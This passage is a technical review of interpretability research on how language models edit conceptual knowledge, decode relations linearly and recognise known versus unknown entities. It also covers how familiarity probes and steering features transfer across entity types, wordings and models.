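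The edits also had little effect on related statements. A model corrected for accepting "Furnishings make noise" should also accept the reasons it is false, namely that furnishings are inanimate and that inanimate objects can't make noise. On PEP3k, GPT-2 XL classified 31% of such supporting statements correctly before the edits and between 31% and 36% afterwards. On 20Q, it classified 39% correctly before and between 38% and 42% afterwards.

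Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, replaced the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another concept. For example, they might define "publisher" as "very tall building", the definition of "skyscraper". Then they checked whether the model had adopted the new definition and whether it still counted instances such as Victoria University Press as publishers.

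With ROME, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reproduced the new definitions with an accuracy of about 92%, or 71% when the prompt was rephrased, but it changed its judgement on only about a third of the instances. The gap was wider with fine-tuning. GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned LLaMA model's definitions with the old and new ones, and rated 366 closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old one, but the model changed its judgement on fewer than 1% of the instances.

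The recall pathway may explain the mismatch. In "The definition of publisher is", the concept is the subject, and the edit changes what the model retrieves for it. In the membership question, the subject is Victoria University Press and the concept is the attribute. Much of the answer may therefore come from what the model has learned about the press, which the edit does not change. If so, the mismatch might be due more to the direction of the question than to the use of concepts, and a similar mismatch could appear with named entities.

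*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) compares concepts with ordinary facts more directly, using ROME to make many edits in a row to LLaMA-2. For the same number of edits, concepts did worse than facts, and both the edits and the model's general abilities deteriorated faster. The paper attributes this to conceptual knowledge being more abstract. However, its concepts come from the classes of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. These classes mostly sort particular things into kinds, and kinds such as publishers and skyscrapers aren't very abstract. The difference could also be due to length, since a definition often has ten words or more, while the attribute in a typical factual edit is a single word or name, such as "Paris".

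### Subject, relation or number of answers

Suppose an experiment works on "The capital of France is" and fails on "The meaning of justice is". It could fail because justice is abstract, but also because the prompts involve different relations, or because the second prompt, unlike the first, has many acceptable answers.

"Number of answers" can mean either a relation's range, which is the number of different attributes it has across all subjects, or the number of acceptable answers for one subject. Capitals have a large range, since nearly every country has its own, but only one acceptable answer per country. The colour of a fruit has a small range but can have several acceptable answers, since apples can be red, green or yellow. The studies here mostly measure range, while the problem with the meaning of justice is mainly the number of acceptable answers.

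The relation matters even when the subject stays the same. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.92 for a country's largest city and 0.88 for its capital, but 0.58 for its currency.

The number of possible answers also seems to matter. Of the 26 factual relations, the 17 with at most 31 possible answers had a mean faithfulness of 0.59, and the other nine averaged 0.26. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst relations were those whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggested that the model may not be able to encode so many possible answers linearly in one layer. But relations with many answers don't always have low faithfulness. The past tense had 76 different answers and a faithfulness of 0.95, while the next evolution of a Pokémon had 44 answers and only 0.15. Perhaps grammatical relations are easier because the answer follows a rule or resembles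 the subject.

Popovič and Färber found a similar link with range, using a probe for a different task. The probe reads the outputs of attention heads just before the model names the object, and predicts which of 16 relations a sentence expresses. Its precision was lower for relations with more distinct objects in Wikidata. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, the F1 score was 99 for "constellation" and 40 for "part of".

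These two relations also differ in their subjects. Only stars and other objects in the sky have a constellation, while almost anything can be part of something, so a probe might recognise "constellation" partly from the kind of subject. Precision was also lower when the same two entities tended to be linked by several relations, and when the example sentences varied more in wording. Popovič and Färber say they can't separate the possible explanations with their evidence.

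Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that the subject matters most. They used the Jacobians from a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", to see which tokens an entity's activation makes likely before the prompt names a relation. For each of 28 relations, they scored how highly the model's eventual answer ranked among these tokens. In OLMo-3-7B, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one subject type, so it wasn't due to people or countries alone. The average number of subjects that share an answer, which is high when the range is small, correlated with faithfulness at only 0.36.

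They conclude that linear decoding depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains. Their score measures how strongly a subject suggests a particular attribute, so it still depends on the relation, which determines the attribute they look up. France is strongly associated with Paris, for example, but few people are strongly associated with their mother's name. If this explanation extends to concepts, linear decoding should work for attributes strongly associated with "justice" and fail for others.

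In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues tested what each term of the formula contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. The formula for capitals gave the right capital for 12 of them. When they kept its b but replaced its Ws with the Ws from the formula for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. For these relations, b seems to supply most of the information about which relation is wanted, and Ws the information about the country.

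The bias relations of Hernandez and colleagues come closest to a test that varies only the kind of subject. Four of them ask for a gender, and the detailed scores cover three of these, with first names, occupations and personal characteristics as subjects. Each has two possible answers. Faithfulness was 0.80 for names, 0.98 for occupations and 0.77 for characteristics, which gives no sign that abstract subjects do much worse than names. However, each figure rests on only about 10 to 16 subjects, and guessing between two answers would get about half of them right.

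A cleaner test needs a relation that applies to both France and justice and has one usual answer for each. Translation is one option:

| Prompt | Subject | Relation | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Country | Capital | One |
| The Spanish word for France is | Country | Translation | One |
| The Spanish word for justice is | Concept | Translation | One |
| A synonym for justice is | Concept | Synonym | Several |

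The two middle prompts differ only in the subject. A researcher could copy the activation at "Germany" into the position of "France" and check whether the answer changes from "Francia" to "Alemania". For the concept, the activation at "freedom" would be copied into the position of "justice", and the answer should change from "justicia" to "libertad". Repeating this for every layer, with dozens of countries and concepts, would show the layer at which the subject's position stops controlling the answer.

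Suppose this happened at layer 18 for countries and layer 12 for concepts. The relation and the number of acceptable answers are the same, so the cause would have to be the subject or something that goes with it, such as how common the word is. If it happened at layer 12 for both but at layer 18 for capitals, the relation would be the likely cause. None of the studies above includes this comparison. A match on translation also might not extend to other relations, since a model may translate words differently from how it recalls facts.

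A patch can also look weaker than it is when a prompt has several acceptable answers. Suppose a researcher copies "Germany" into the prompt "A city in France is", and the model gives Berlin a probability of 0.4, Munich 0.3 and Hamburg 0.2. The patch has moved 90% of the probability to German cities, but a program that accepts only Berlin would count only 40%. The same would happen with synonyms for "justice". Experiments on concepts should therefore add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, or use relations that have only one.

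### What "unknown" could mean for a concept

Abstract subjects get little attention in these studies. RAVEL has no entity type for them, Agarwal doesn't report the opposites separately, and most of the concepts that Wang and colleagues edited are kinds of concrete things. Rohweder and colleagues left out occupations, tasks, characteristics and degrees because they consider "{} is known for" a category error for such subjects. But of the other neutral prompts they tried on Qwen3-8B, "Facts about {}:" worked about as well for named entities. That prompt also makes sense for abstract subjects, as in "Facts about justice:", so researchers could use it to extend the method to concepts.

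Research on recognition and hallucination is also difficult to extend to concepts because it compares known entities with unknown ones. None of the studies above sorts concepts into known and unknown. Ferrando and colleagues' rule counts correct attributes, but a concept such as justice has no fixed set of attributes to check.

One alternative is to test the model on instances, as Wang and colleagues did before editing a concept. A researcher could count a concept as known if the model correctly judges whether, say, nine out of ten instances belong to it. This would work for "publisher" or "mammal" but less well for "justice", because people disagree about which laws and verdicts are just. True-or-false statements like those of Gupta and colleagues might help, if nearly everyone agrees on the answers.

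Even with a good test, unknown concepts would be hard to find. Any capable model has seen "justice" many times, so the unknown group would have to consist of rare terms, such as "usufruct", the right to use and profit from someone else's property. The known and unknown groups would then also differ in how common their words are. In addition, a model can often work out what a rare term means from its parts. A model that had never seen "antinatalism" could infer that it is a view opposed to having children, but it couldn't infer an unfamiliar athlete's height from the athlete's name.

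For a well-known concept, it makes more sense to ask whether the model can recall a particular fact. For example, "Who coined the term 'entropy'?" has a checkable answer, Rudolf Clausius, and a model that is very familiar with entropy can still get it wrong.

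## Recognition features found across players, films, cities and songs

Athletes and films are easier to sort into known and unknown than concepts, because a program can ask a model for a player's birthplace or a film's director and check the reply. Ferrando and colleagues did this for basketball players, films, cities and songs. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish known from unknown entities of all four types, and found some in each of the three models they tested. They conclude that these features generalise across diverse entity types. But they used all four types to choose the features, so their main results don't show whether the features would also work for a fifth type.

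### Labelling the entities

| Type | Entities taken from Wikidata | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, date of birth, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year of publication, genre |

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models from Google. Ferrando and colleagues later repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each attribute, the model had to complete a sentence, and a program compared the completion with the value in Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. They counted an entity as known only if the model got at least two attributes right, and they excluded entities with exactly one right.

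The rule is more lenient for types with more attributes. Suppose a model knows nothing about an entity but has a 10% chance of guessing each attribute correctly. It would get at least two right for 2.8% of players, 5.2% of cities and songs, and 11.4% of films. Some attributes are also easier to guess. A song's genre is often pop or rock, whereas a guess at a player's date of birth is almost never right. The films and songs classed as known may therefore include more unfamiliar entities than the players classed as known.

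Discarding the middle group makes the other two easier to tell apart. If a model can recall that a minor film is a comedy but nothing else about it, the test set excludes the film. Users will ask about many such entities, so a detector would probably do worse in practice than on this test set.

### Choosing features by their worst type

Ferrando and colleagues put half of the entities in a training set, 10% in a validation set and 40% in a test set. For each name in the training set, they recorded which features were active at its last token. They gave each feature a separation score for each type:

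score for unknown entities = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known players has a score of 0.6 for unknown players. The score for known entities is calculated by subtracting in the opposite order, so this feature scores -0.6 for known players. Any activation above zero counts as active, so the score doesn't depend on how strong the activation is.

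They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. These invented numbers show how the rule works for two features that tend to be active on unknown entities:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Feature B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Feature A has the better average, but the rule chooses feature B because B's lowest score, 0.50, is higher than A's, 0.25. The rule therefore doesn't select a feature just because it scores extremely well on players. To make sure the features were specific to names, Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They applied the rule twice, to get one known-entity feature and one unknown-entity feature for each model.

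In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best features for all four types rose over the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The highest score that any feature reached on its worst type also rose towards the middle layers. This suggests that the early layers contain weaker features that work for only some types, while the middle layers contain features that work for all four. The best features were also in the middle layers of the other two models.

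A small edit to a name can change which feature is active. In the examples for Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on Michael Joordan, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These examples are hand-picked, but "20 Angry Men" contains only common words, so the unknown-entity feature can't simply detect rare words.

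### Steering towards refusal

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base models, which only continue text. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features also affect the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained to decline some questions so that it would make up fewer answers. They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the markers that end the user's message, then searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, such as a claim to have no access to real-time information.

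The unsteered model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four entity types, and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature lowered refusals slightly and led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, the nonexistent player. Ferrando and colleagues also changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction to decline questions, something that adding the feature could not show alone.

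The steering was strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. If the two were at right angles, the added vector would account for 80% of the squared length of the result (2²/(1² + 2²)). Stronger steering doesn't always lead to more refusals. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. It declined at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a soccer player at 500 and declined again at 600. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550.

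*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering at a strength of 400, on 400 questions about entities that were unknown according to the original labels. The number of questions without a substantive answer rose from 132 to 316. The model switched from answering to not answering on 197 questions and did the reverse on 13. The increase was similar across the types, ranging from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films. The final rate of 79% is lower than the original result of almost 100%, but the studies counted differently, since the original searched for phrases and the 2026 paper sorted replies into categories. Replies that rejected the entity or the premise of the question rose from 43 to 105. Any of these that deny the entity exists are false, since the entities come from Wikidata.

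*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also found that steering a Polish model along a familiarity direction could make it refuse more or less often. Steering along random directions of the same size garbled the output and never produced a refusal.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) got a different result. It found a direction that detected fake entities with an AUROC of 1.0 from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely changed the model's behaviour and, if anything, led to more made-up answers. A different direction did produce refusals but was only a weak detector. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the two directions were 78 to 83 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.12 to 0.20). Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction restored part of the effect. Ferrando and colleagues also chose their features for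 detection, so the disagreement probably comes from something else, such as how each study found its direction, how strongly it steered or which models it used.

### Recall in each of the four types

Averages over CounterFact can hide an entity type for which models recall facts differently. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this by reporting their patching results separately for players, films, cities and songs.

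Researchers patched the model by copying activations from a prompt about a known entity into the same prompt about an unknown one. Suppose the model answers "Lakers" for a known player and "Warriors" for an unknown one. Logits are the model's scores for tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If the logit for "Lakers" is 4 points above the logit for "Warriors" in the known player's run, and 3 points above it in the unknown player's run after the patch, the patch has recovered 3/4 of that 4-point gap.

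In both Gemma models and for all four entity types, attention heads in early layers gathered the name at its last token, and heads in later layers moved attributes from there to the answer position. Some heads served several types. For example, head 3 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B promoted "NBA" and "basketball" for the player Kawhi Leonard, "German" and "Germany" for the town of Detmold, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic".

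This head and another in layer 18 paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. To test whether the recognition features contribute to the difference, Ferrando and colleagues added them at the last token of the name. The known-entity feature should increase attention to unknown names, and the unknown-entity feature should reduce attention to known ones. They compared each feature with ten random features on 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction:

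| Model | Known-entity feature | Unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The unknown-entity feature may therefore disrupt recall by making later heads attend less to the name. It had little such effect in Gemma 2 9B, but the feature that ranked second under the selection rule had that effect in nine of ten comparisons. So the feature that best detects unknown entities isn't necessarily the one that most affects recall.

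Steering also changed refusals less in the two larger models than in Gemma 2 2B. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested questions about known entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature increased refusals, and removing its direction from the weights reduced them, but adding the known-entity feature did not.

The models were also asked to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they were sure they knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature to known names moved the model towards "no", while adding the known-entity feature to unknown names moved it slightly further towards "yes". Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly.

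### An uncertainty feature for three types

A model can recognise an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They read the activation at the answer position, before the model had written anything, and excluded questions the model declined to answer.

This experiment used Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2. They scored each feature with a t-statistic, the difference between its average activation on right and wrong answers divided by the standard error of that difference. They again chose the feature whose worst result across entity types was best. On the test set, that feature had an AUROC of 0.732 and, with a cut-off chosen on the validation set, an F1 score of 72.

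This result covers only films, cities and songs. Gemma 2B IT declined almost every question about players, which left too few answers to compare. Gemma's training may have made it more cautious about people than about other entities, but the experiment didn't test this.

In ordinary web text, the feature is active where information is missing. Examples include a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a patient whose condition the hospital did not disclose, and a game whose platforms the developer has yet to announce. None of these passages is a prompt for an attribute of a film, city or song. They make it more plausible that the feature would also be active for other types of entity, but they don't show that it would distinguish right from wrong answers about those entities.

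### Newer songs and other kinds of names

Ferrando and colleagues also checked the recognition features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The labels for older entities depend on the models' answers, but the release dates of these songs make it unlikely that the models learned about them.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
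| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

In each model, the unknown-entity feature was active on far more of the new songs than the known-entity feature was. In Gemma 2 2B, it was active about 100 times as often on these titles as on tokens of ordinary web text, where it is active only 0.5% of the time. But it was inactive on 47% of the songs in Gemma 2 2B, 45% in Gemma 2 9B and 24% in Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither feature. A detector that relied only on the unknown-entity feature would therefore miss many songs that the model has never encountered.

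Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. Even a new song can have the same title as an old one, or a title that is a common phrase. Repeating the test with newly built bridges or newly approved drugs might give different rates, because their names are less likely to be reused.

The evidence for other types consists of 40 sentences written by a language model. Twenty mention well-known things, including Walmart, Instagram, the Mona Lisa, the Acropolis, the Andes and the theory of evolution. The other twenty mostly contain fantasy names, such as the Zanthar civilization, Quixium alloy and the Glibberthorn plant. Ferrando and colleagues highlight where the two features of Gemma 2 2B are active in these sentences and take the results as a sign that the features are highly general.

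The sentences add companies, works of art, landmarks, a mountain range, materials and a plant to the four types, but they don't include a controlled comparison within any of the added types. For example, there is no obscure company to compare with Walmart and no known plant to compare with the unknown Glibberthorn. Most of the fantasy names also have unusual spellings and appear in sentences about druids, sailors or alchemists, so a feature might be active because of the spelling or the setting. A better set would put known and unknown entities of each type into the same sentence, such as "The company Walmart was founded in" and the same words with a small haulage firm's name in place of Walmart.

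### What selection on four types can show

A high worst-type score is evidence of a feature shared across players, films, cities and songs. If the model used a separate feature for each type, each feature would score well on its own type and close to zero on the other three. The steering results also support a shared component, since one direction produced refusals for all four types.

The test set guards against features that fit the training names by chance, which is a risk when choosing among thousands of candidates. But it consists of more players, films, cities and songs, so it doesn't show how well the features work on other types of entity.

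In the invented example, if songs were left out of the selection, feature A's lowest score would be 0.80 and the rule would choose it over B, even though A scores only 0.25 on songs. A feature selected on all four original types could likewise score poorly on a fifth. Ferrando and colleagues could have estimated this risk by choosing a feature on three types, testing it on the fourth, and repeating the process with each type left out in turn. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* uses the same four types, so it doesn't show whether the features work on a fifth either.

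Entities of all four types have names, most of them short, and Wikidata lists at least three attributes for each. The prompts also introduce each entity with its type, as in "the player" or "the movie". A feature that works under these conditions may be less reliable for a species with a Latin name or a law that people usually refer to by its number.

### The token-likelihood explanation

A recognition feature might only reflect how predictable a name is. After "Michael", "Jordan" is a likely next token, while "Joordan" is not. Ferrando and colleagues call this the token likelihood hypothesis. If it were true, the feature would be weak evidence of whether the model knows any facts about the entity.

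Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only track how predictable a token is. They ran the models on a large collection of web text and compared each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token at that position. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature. In the other two models, the correlations were between 0.003 and 0.062. The features were also active on only 0.2% to 2.6% of tokens, whereas ordinary text has many tokens that are hard to predict. The researchers conclude that predictability alone can't explain the features.

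The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a feature that is almost always off can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If a feature is simply on or off, the correlation is

r = d × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it is on, and d is how much more probable those tokens are than the rest, in standard deviations. For the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, p is 0.006 and r is 0.067, which gives a d of about 0.9. The tokens on which this feature is active may therefore be much more predictable than average, even though r is tiny.

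For the unknown-entity feature in the same model, a correlation of zero fits the reply better, although Ferrando and colleagues find that tokens that activate such features tend to be somewhat less predictable than average. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable. For example, an obscure player called Michael Johnson would have a predictable surname, but the model would have no facts about him to recall.

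### Known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Declining to answer seems to be the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. Anthropic researchers concluded this in 2025 using attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features raise or lower one another on a single prompt.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and their main input came from features active on almost any chat prompt. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed to their activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

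Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it give a word suggesting uncertainty. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, steering with the unknown-entity feature did make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. The researchers also had to use strengths well above the features' normal activations, and they suspect they have found only part of the mechanism.

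The circuit also suggests how recognition can lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name therefore probably led the model to answer, even though it could not recall his papers.

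These recognition experiments cover only four people (Jordan, Batkin, Karpathy and Batson) and two relations (the sport someone plays and a paper someone wrote). They help explain how familiarity can affect refusal, but they include no films, cities or songs, and four names are too few to estimate how often the circuit works this way even for people.

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, also used the name Michael Batkin. Doubling the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan and adding them to a prompt about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. Because these features were specific to Jordan, they may have supplied information about his sport as well as a signal that the name was familiar. With Arabic prompts, doubling worked for the Eiffel Tower but not for Jordan, though one landmark and one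 athlete are too few to show whether entity type explains the difference.

### Listing the names a model recognises

All these experiments start with names that researchers chose. *Enumerating objects a model "knows" using entity-detection features* describes a way to get the names from the model instead. The post searches GPT-2 Small, an early model, for pairs of tokens that the model treats as a known name. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

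The author found a neuron in the first layer with an activation of about 2 on many known pairs and very little on unknown ones. Part of its input comes from an attention head that attends strongly from the second token of a known pair to the first, such as from "Kong" to "Hong". For an unknown pair, the head spreads its attention over about five previous tokens. The author used the head's weights to narrow the 2.5 billion pairs to about 1 million, then calculated which of these would activate the neuron strongly. This search requires no text or list of entities, although the author checked a few examples to find the neuron.

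The resulting list includes places (Kansas City, the Dead Sea), companies (General Motors, Electronic Arts), people (Tiger Woods, Elizabeth Warren), films, games and sports teams. Nobody selected the neuron for its worst score across these types, so the variety is independent evidence that a single component can be active on many kinds of name. But the neuron is in a different model and a much earlier layer than the Gemma features, so it doesn't show that those features are active on the same range of names.

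The author estimates that at least half of the pairs are real. Many of the others combine a plausible first part with a familiar second part, such as "Serge Johnson", "Marshall Kong" and "Capitol dioxide". The author suggests that common first names raise the neuron's activation even when the full name is unfamiliar. Later layers may correct such mistakes, but the post does not test this.

The list also contains "ice cream", "mutual fund", "fossil fuels" and "pepper spray". The neuron may therefore be detecting familiar word pairs, whether or not they name a particular thing. If so, it would activate on some common nouns as well as on people and places, but its activation would not show that the model can recall facts about them.

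## Training a probe on one entity type and testing it on another

Ferrando and colleagues used players, films, cities and songs both to choose their recognition features and to test them. A transfer test is stricter, because it leaves the test type out of the training altogether. Running one for every pair of types gives a transfer matrix, with a row for each training type and a column for each test type. These invented AUROC values show how to read one:

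| Trained on | Tested on athletes | Tested on cities | Tested on songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Cities | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Songs | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The diagonal of the matrix holds each probe's score on new names of the type it was trained on. Other scores are best compared with the diagonal value in the same column. For example, the athlete probe scores 0.72 on songs, and a probe trained on songs reaches only 0.75, so little is lost in the transfer. The matrix doesn't have to be symmetrical. Here the athlete probe works well on cities, while the city probe does much worse on athletes.

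### Places and dates

An early test with held-out types concerned locations and dates instead of familiarity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models at the last token of a name. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, the year of death of historical figures, the release date of creative works and the publication date of news headlines.

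Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe trained on a mixture of types can be misleading. Suppose a model stores the latitude of cities along one direction, u, and the latitude of lakes along a perpendicular direction, v. A probe with the weights u + v would read both correctly, although the two types have no direction in common. A probe trained only on cities would learn u and fail on lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out each type in turn, training the probe on the other types and testing it on the one held out.

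They measured the result with the proximity error. For a given lake, this is the share of all entities whose predicted location is closer to the lake's true location than the lake's own prediction is. A perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. These are the averages for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Error with the type in training | Error with the type held out |
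|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| Places in the US | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Places in New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The errors mostly rose but stayed well below 0.5, which suggests that the model represents location and time similarly across entity types. However, Gurnee and Tegmark never held out a type that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places in the world dataset or songs among the creative works. So they tested whether a probe trained largely on towns and cities works on landmarks, but not the reverse.

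The large increase for creative works probably came mainly from an offset in the probe's predictions, such as dating every film several years too early, since the dates were still in roughly the right order.

Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole countries and decades when training probes. Leaving out a country raised the error for world places from 0.071 to 0.164, a bigger increase than from leaving out an entity type. For creative works, leaving out a decade raised the error only from 0.105 to 0.122, a smaller increase than from leaving out a type.

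Some individual neurons responded to location or time for all the entity types in the study's datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fixing the activation of one time neuron at different values changed the predicted decade of a song, a film and a book. This is causal evidence of a shared component, although it rests on one example of each type. The place and creative-work datasets left out most obscure entities, so these experiments don't show whether a signal for familiarity would transfer between entity types.

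### Familiarity in four Polish models

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a preprint from July 2026, Grzegorz Brzezinka directly tested whether a familiarity probe transfers from one type of entity to another. He used four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, and tested them on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type has 42 each of famous, obscure and invented names. The famous names include Robert Lewandowski, Warsaw, Adam Mickiewicz and Frédéric Chopin, and the invented ones follow the usual patterns of Polish names.

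The labels depend on how Brzezinka chose the names, not on the models' answers. The probes learned to separate famous from invented names using the activation at the last token of the prompt. He preferred this position to the last token of the name, where an odd spelling affects the activation more directly. But the activation at the end of the prompt can also reflect the wording of the whole question.

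Each probe was trained on 84 names, and each activation has 1,536 to 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training names, even a random one. Brzezinka therefore scored the probes on names outside the training set. He also reported only the best layer, which raises the scores somewhat. When he shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the procedure, the best layer averaged about 0.65, and the top 5% of runs scored above 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A score therefore has to be well above 0.74, rather than 0.5, to be convincing.

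The real within-type scores easily cleared this bar, at 0.99 to 1.00 for every type and model. Transfer was also good on average:

| Model | Mean of all 12 transfers | Between athletes, writers and musicians | To or from cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 4.5B | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| 7B | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.853 |
| 11B | 0.931 | 0.996 | 0.867 |

(The last two columns follow from the overall means and the gaps that Brzezinka reports between the two groups, since each group contains six transfers.)

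Probes transferred almost perfectly between the three types of people. All the large drops involved cities. The two lowest scores came from probes trained on cities, which scored 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model. A score of 0.637 means that the probe ranked a famous athlete and an invented one in the wrong order in more than a third of pairs.

Even these low scores may overstate how well the probes transfer. Brzezinka reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. If he also did this for the transfer matrix, the 0.637 could come from a probe that ranked the invented athlete above the famous one in 63.7% of pairs.

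### "Who is" and "what is"

The prompts for people began with "Kim jest" ("Who is") and those for cities with "Czym jest" ("What is"), so a drop in transfer could be due to the wording of the question or the type of entity. To separate the two, Brzezinka asked about writers and cities again with the same question, "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"), and trained new probes for both types.

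| Model | Writers to cities, shared question | Cities to writers, shared question |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | at least 0.999 | 0.978 |
| 4.5B | at least 0.999 | 0.918 |
| 7B | at least 0.999 | 0.825 |
| 11B | at least 0.999 | 0.816 |

When the question was the same for both entity types, probes trained on writers identified famous cities almost perfectly. The earlier drop in performance from writers to cities must therefore have come from the difference in wording.

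The wording must have done more than shift all the activations by the same amount. If a new question added the same vector c to every activation, the probe's score would change from w·h + b to

w·(h + c) + b = w·h + b + w·c

Adding the same vector c to every activation would change every name's score by w·c, so the names' order and the AUROC would stay the same. The change from "who" to "what" must have affected how the activations of famous and invented names differ, at least along the probe's direction, w.

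Other changes of wording have had less effect. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka replaced the Polish "Who is" or "What is" with English and left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language and tested on new names in the other kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC in the four Bielik models, but only 74% to 93% in two Gemma-4 models from Google. *HACK* (2025), which studies hallucinations about facts that a model knows, found that probes lost less than 5% when the prompt setting changed. Gurnee and Tegmark got almost the same results whether or not the prompt asked for the location or date, though putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably worse.

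Perhaps the change from "who" to "what" matters more because "what" calls for a different kind of answer. A researcher could test this by training a probe on writers with prompts that begin "Who is" and testing it on other writers with prompts that begin "What do you know about", which would change the wording while keeping the entity type the same.

Even with the shared question, probes trained on cities reached only about 0.82 on writers in the two larger models, although probes trained on writers were close to perfect on the same names. Brzezinka did not repeat the test with athletes or musicians, so there are no scores with matched wording to compare with the 0.637 and 0.652. In his abstract, he attributes the large drops to the prompt template, but the control supports this only for transfer into cities.

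Brzezinka suggests that activations for places vary less, so probes fitted to them generalise less well. Alternatively, the activations for famous cities may contain two useful signals, one that marks any familiar name and one that marks important places. A probe trained on writers could use only the general signal, which would also work on cities. A probe trained on cities could use both, and would do worse on writers the more it relied on the signal for important places. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

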